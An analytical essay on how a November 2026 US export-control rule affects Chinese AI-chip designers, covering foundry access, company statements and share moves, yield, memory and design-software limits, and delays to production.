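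Chinese designers can still have chips made abroad if the chips are slow enough. According to Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a designer can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and if BIS finds that the chip is not controlled, a foreign foundry can make it as before. The Chinese chip designer Rockchip told investors that the new BIS rule does not affect it because it already uses such requests, along with export licences, for its advanced chips made abroad (第一财经, *瑞芯微：公司不受此次BIS新规影响*, 2026). Rockchip does not make large data-centre accelerators. An accelerator designed to stay just below the limits would be a harder case for BIS, which has already required a licence for the H20.

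### How Chinese chipmakers answered the November rule

Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame design accelerators for sale to many customers and rely on other firms to make them. They show what happens to a Chinese company that has its own designers but loses its foreign foundry, though they are not clients of design houses in the usual sense.

All three tried to reassure investors. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* summarises what they said:

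- **Biren** said it had already replaced the relevant components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. A Chinese newspaper reported that Chinese suppliers now make and package its chips.
- **Iluvatar CoreX** said production was normal and that it had close partnerships with several Chinese suppliers.
- **Enflame** said it had a healthy order backlog and was working with Chinese partners to develop data-centre chips on a domestic supply chain.

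Biren describes a change it has completed, while Enflame describes chips still in development and does not make clear who manufactures the ones it sells today. None of the statements includes a number of wafers, a yield or a delivery date. A company can also truthfully say "production is normal" for months after losing its foundry if it still has wafers to package.

Enflame's shares fell 20 per cent on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, while two other accelerator designers also fell, MetaX by 15 per cent and Moore Threads by 8 per cent. On 25 November, even after Iluvatar and Enflame had issued their statements, Biren fell 25 per cent and Iluvatar 19 per cent. Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX all reached their lowest prices since listing.

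The share price falls are a poor measure of what each company lost. BIS put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, so Biren has had three years to find domestic suppliers, and the new rule should change less for it than for most. Yet its shares had the largest one-day fall of the five. The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) also mentions other bad news in the same week, including Nvidia's suspension of some shipments to China and a shareholder lawsuit against Alibaba.

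In the week the rule took effect, shares in Chinese chip designers fell by more than 13 per cent while those in chip manufacturers rose by 8.5 per cent, according to 中财网. Investors evidently expected the rule to bring Chinese foundries orders and hurt designers. A week earlier they had expected designers to gain. The accelerator designer Cambricon was heading for a weekly rise of about 22 per cent after Nvidia's chief executive resigned and worries grew about access to American chips, China Money Network reported in *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Chinese designers benefit when their customers cannot buy foreign chips, but only if they can get their own chips made.

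### What still limits a chip designed in China

Foundry capacity is the most immediate limit. Economic Observer cites market reports that TSMC has paused orders for processes of 16 nanometres or finer from mainland customers affected by the rule who lack a US licence, and that Samsung has told some customers it is suspending supply of chips awaiting review. TSMC had not answered the newspaper's questions.

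If the reports are right, customers are now seeking Chinese foundries for far more than accelerators. The rule also covers chips for phones, cars and optical networks, and 中财网 reports that phone makers such as Xiaomi and OPPO face delays. Some of their chips need the same scarce production lines as accelerators, so the rule could reduce the number of accelerators China makes even if every Chinese foundry runs at full capacity. 中财网 also summarises broker forecasts of shortages in 2027 and 2028, though brokers who recommend chip shares have an interest in predicting strong demand.

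**Yield.** The yield is the share of dies that work, and it matters most for large chips. SMIC has no access to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest circuits, so it has to print some layers in several steps with older machines, and every extra step is another chance for a defect. A common simple model is:

Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

A Chinese foundry can have plenty of machines and still produce few large accelerators if its defect rate is high. In an example with invented defect rates, 67 per cent of accelerator dies measuring 4 square centimetres work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At 0.5, only 14 per cent work, so the foundry needs about five times as many wafers for the same number of good dies. Cutting the design into four dies of 1 square centimetre raises the yield at the higher defect rate to 61 per cent, but a packager then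 has to join the dies, and the links between them use power and take up space. Designers can often rescue a faulty die by switching off the damaged part, so the share of usable dies may be higher than these figures.

The fastest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard for China to import separately, so a company that builds its accelerator at home has to use stockpiled memory, buy from a Chinese maker such as CXMT, or settle for a slower type. VeriSilicon already blames rising memory prices and a substrate shortage for part of the pressure on its production margins.

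Chinese engineers also still depend on American design software. The three big vendors have lost ground in China but still hold nearly 70 per cent of the market there, according to Reinsch and Junusova's CSIS report, which elsewhere puts the figure at over 80 per cent. Of the 140 companies in the world market for this software, 87 are Chinese, but Reinsch and Junusova think they are far from catching up. New toolmakers are at a disadvantage because the established ones work closely with foundries to prepare their software for each new process. The US government used this dependence in May 2025, when it required licences for sales of design software to China. It lifted the requirement in July.

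These limits make it hard to estimate how many accelerators China can produce, and forecasts from 2025 differed widely. In June of that year Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 for 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum for the whole Ascend range. Counting dies instead of finished chips widens the gap, because each 910C contains two. Neither figure includes chips from companies such as Enflame or those designed by VeriSilicon, which compete with Huawei's for the same Chinese foundries.

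### The same chip, a weaker chip or no chip

A client refused by a foreign design house could get an equivalent chip from someone else, accept one that is slower or arrives later, or give up. Only in the first case would the controls have moved the work without slowing it.

| Client | Most likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, ordering below the limits | A similar chip, but later | Talks with several foreign suppliers since 2024, and no chip launched by February 2026 |
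| Accelerator companies that used TSMC or Samsung | A weaker or later chip | Biren and others have moved or are moving to Chinese suppliers, but give no volumes |
| Designers of slower, ordinary chips | The same chip from the same foundry, perhaps after a wait | Rockchip's statement |
| Small firms with no place at a Chinese foundry | Possibly no chip | The shortage of capacity, but no documented case |

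Delay is the best-documented effect of losing a foreign supplier. VeriSilicon says that a design takes nine to 12 months and production another six to 18. At that pace, a client that lost its foreign foundry in November 2026 and started again with a new design would receive its full order between February 2028 and May 2029. A company that only needs to adapt an existing layout to a Chinese foundry's process could be faster, but it would have to replace any licensed blocks that work only with the old process.

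Many of these chips will probably be weaker too, given McGuire's estimate of how far the best Chinese accelerators trail the best American ones. But that comparison may overstate what a refused client loses. ByteDance could not have bought Nvidia's best chip without a licence, so its loss is better measured against the chip that Broadcom or Qualcomm could lawfully have supplied, which also had to stay below the limits. A Chinese foundry making a chip for a Chinese customer doesn't have to stay below those limits. With enough good dies and memory, a Chinese-made accelerator could be faster than the permitted foreign one, though probably less efficient.

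The lack of documented cases of clients getting no chip is weak evidence that this is rare, because a start-up that abandons an accelerator has little reason to announce it. Listed companies such as Biren, by contrast, have to tell investors how they are coping.

### Lost design services or lost foundries

Most Chinese companies that lose a foreign design house have also lost access to a foreign foundry or soon will. Phytium, for example, lost its design house, Alchip, and its foundry, TSMC, at about the same time, so its later difficulties cannot show which loss mattered more.

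ByteDance's project with Broadcom gives some evidence that Chinese clients are limited more by access to foundries than by access to design help. The design was reportedly well under way before TSMC had to stop making such chips, which would mean that ByteDance had the design help but lacked the foundry. VeriSilicon's growth also suggests this, because it shows that Chinese clients can hire people to design advanced chips.

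Clients that lost only their design house or only their foundry would provide better evidence. A company that switched from a foreign design house to VeriSilicon before November 2026 but stayed with TSMC would show how many months of delay losing the designer caused and how it affected the finished chip's speed. A company that kept its engineers but moved from TSMC to SMIC would show the effect of losing the foundry. For either comparison, researchers would need to know who did the layout, when the design reached tape-out, which process it used and how many working chips came back. Chinese companies rarely publish this information for individual products.

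VeriSilicon's quarterly reports offer a rougher test. In the first nine months of 2026, the company earned 707 million yuan from design and 1.9 billion from production. It had 119 chip products in production and 65 designs waiting to enter it. If design revenue at 7 nanometres and below holds up in 2027 while the number of waiting designs grows, the foundries are the bottleneck. If clients stop ordering advanced designs, production revenue will fall later, and it will be harder to tell whether they gave up because they had no foundry or moved the work in-house.
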